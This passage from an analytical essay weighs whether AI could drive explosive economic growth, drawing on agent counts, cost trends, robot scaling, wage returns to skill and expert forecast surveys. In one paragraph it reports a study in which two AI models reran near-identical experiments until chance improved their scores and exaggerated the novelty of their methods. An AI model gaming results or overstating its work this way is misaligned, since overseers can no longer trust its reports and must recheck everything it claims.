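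Seven million digital workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per chip. If a chip costs $30,000, each worker costs about $2,000, far less than Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000. At that cost, their formula gives growth well above 30 percent a year. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, each worker costs $36,000, and the formula gives about 16 percent before depreciation. Both cost figures leave out buildings, power supplies and robots. The estimates also depend on AI being able to do every task, which it can't.

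Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could simulate at most 100 million workers, by dividing their total computing power by that of a human brain. The same method gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers, while counting tokens gives about 7 million from the same chips, or 70 times as many. Epoch AI adds that even 7 million workers who could fully replace people would be too few for explosive growth, because the world's workforce is about a hundred times larger.

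The number of AI agents is rising quickly, though. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory chip shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI processors manufacturers could build, and how many agents (continuously running sessions of a model) those processors could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using today's best models. Because agents can run around the clock, they would work as many hours per week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

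Li and Bye count hours of work but not its quality, and data centers may not be ready in time for all the chips. They also doubt there will be enough demand. If only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but at their present growth rate the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

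So far, the supply of AI has fallen short of demand. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply was growing too. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. A shortage suggests that buyers value AI's work at more than it costs, at least for the tasks they now give it. It also keeps prices up, which slows the replacement of human workers.

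### The price of a fixed level of ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

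If the cost of real work fell as fast, a digital worker that cost $150,000, roughly what a person costs over the life of the hardware, would cost $5,600 after about 15 months. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, that is low enough for 30 percent growth even if all capital wears out at 30 percent a year. The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly with time, by about 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches it. At that rate, the same reduction would take a little over two years.

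Falling prices support the case that human-level AI could be enough. Matching people is a fixed target, and the price of reaching a fixed level of capability has dropped rapidly. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the most capable models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. A company that needs the best available AI may therefore see no savings, while one that needs only a competent travel agent could see its bill keep falling once AI can do the whole job.

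Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to market costs. Test questions have known answers, but someone has to check real work, and the wages for checking it don't fall 13-fold a year. AI also hasn't reached the level of performance needed for whole jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 it tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

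### Robots

AI is further behind at physical work. Benjamin Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that robots today "barely have the dexterity of a toddler", though they are improving quickly. The market analyst Marco Wang reports that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, ten times as many as the year before. Only about a tenth of them went into real-world use, mostly in small trials.

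In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They expect almost unlimited demand for robots that could replace workers at a fraction of the cost, so the limit would be how fast companies could make the robots. They estimate this from how quickly other industries have expanded, how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can deliver.

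Todd estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls 20 percent each time production doubles, as the cost of solar panels did. Raising production from 20,000 robots a year to 100 million takes a little over 12 doublings, which would cut the cost to about $6,500. If production doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in the late 2030s. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days, after robots run their own factories and nanotechnology then replaces them. Doubling in days is a claim about the ultimate limit, and the earlier steps only require robots about as capable as a factory worker.

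### What greater ability is worth

The relation between test scores and wages is the closest thing to a measured price of intelligence. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) compared workers' wages with their scores on an international test of adults' skills. Among mid-career workers, those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy, roughly the gap between the middle of the population and the 84th percentile, earned 18 percent more on average. In the United States the difference was 28 percent, the largest of any country in the study.

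Even if each further standard deviation added another 28 percent, the American figure, a worker would have to be more than nine standard deviations above average to earn ten times the average wage. In a population of eight billion, one wouldn't expect to find anybody even seven above. The calculation can't be used to estimate the wage of a mind that far above average, because no data exist there and a test that people can finish may not measure such a mind. It is also unknown where Erdil and Besiroglu's "brain twice as large" would fall on such a scale.

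Schooling and family background presumably account for part of the wage difference, which would make the effect of ability smaller. But wages, like the Swedish earnings data, leave out most of the value of discoveries.

Research by AI provides more direct evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. They compared the results with a recent method, devised by humans and unseen by either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

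OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for the slower training its method caused. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of its result, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

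This test is demanding because the models had to match a successful published invention, and a typical human researcher with the same budget might well have failed too. It also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. But the misleading reports matter because a laboratory that has to check everything its AI researchers claim saves much less of its staff's time. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described a similar division of labor at AI companies: AI runs experiments and tests some of its own ideas, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

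### Famous problems and ordinary growth

AI has already achieved results in mathematics that no person had, including one on the Jacobian conjecture, but economic growth has so far remained ordinary. US output grew an average of 2.4 percent a year over the five years leading up to 2025, according to historical data in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

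The comparison can't show that superhuman intelligence is worth little to the economy. The growth figures end before the recent results in mathematics. Proving theorems is also a tiny part of the economy, and a proof adds nothing to measured output until someone uses it to make something. Models with strong bottlenecks and models of explosive growth both predict little effect while AI surpasses people at only a few tasks, so slow growth now is no reason to prefer either kind of model.

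Adoption also takes time. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. That is quick for a new technology, but taking over some tasks is much less than replacing workers.

US growth figures are becoming harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output by the first quarter of 2026, and this spending raises measured output whether or not the finished data centers are useful. The information technology boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points, so AI could be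 having a substantial effect that no one can yet identify in the data.

### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth first without assuming any scenario, then under each of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030.

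In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and completes years of research in months or days. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

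The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth. The last column gives the range from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | Expected, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | Range for rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
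| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a rounded figure of "around 4%" for the experts' forecasts under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calculates in a summary of the same title that the economists' 3.5 percent would bring US output to $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than in their ordinary forecast. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, it would reach that size in a little over three years.

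Explosive growth refers to growth in the whole world, not just the United States, but that hardly narrows the gap. If AI progresses rapidly, even the typical AI expert gives only a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 9.3 percent. A few experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped such forecasts at 10 percent when they combined the groups' full distributions.

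None of the scenarios separates AI that matches people from AI that surpasses them. The moderate scenario combines human-level driving with programming that AI can only partly automate. The rapid scenario changes the quality, speed and range of tasks together, so a respondent who expected 5 percent growth could have been thinking of better science or of more workers. The scenarios are even less clear about price. Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do, but they didn't say how much cheaper it might become. A digital worker that costs as much as a person and one that costs a hundredth as much would both fit the rapid scenario, though by Erdil and Besiroglu's formula only the second could make growth explosive.

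The economists' most common reasons for expecting modest growth resemble those in the bottleneck models. They expected human labor to hold back some sectors and noted that electrification and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited aging populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants, chip supplies and data centers. Several doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. But no developed country has been able to buy more workers with its output, which weakens that precedent. Some also thought growth might suffer if many people stopped working, but that would happen only if machines didn't take over their work.

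Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from views of how fast AI would improve. Their panel was small. They contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, only two of whom came from their list of especially well-known economists. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference.

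The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles. Some added that US output might stop being a meaningful measure after so much change. The Forecasting Research Institute does not list Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from a growing digital workforce among either group's main reasons.
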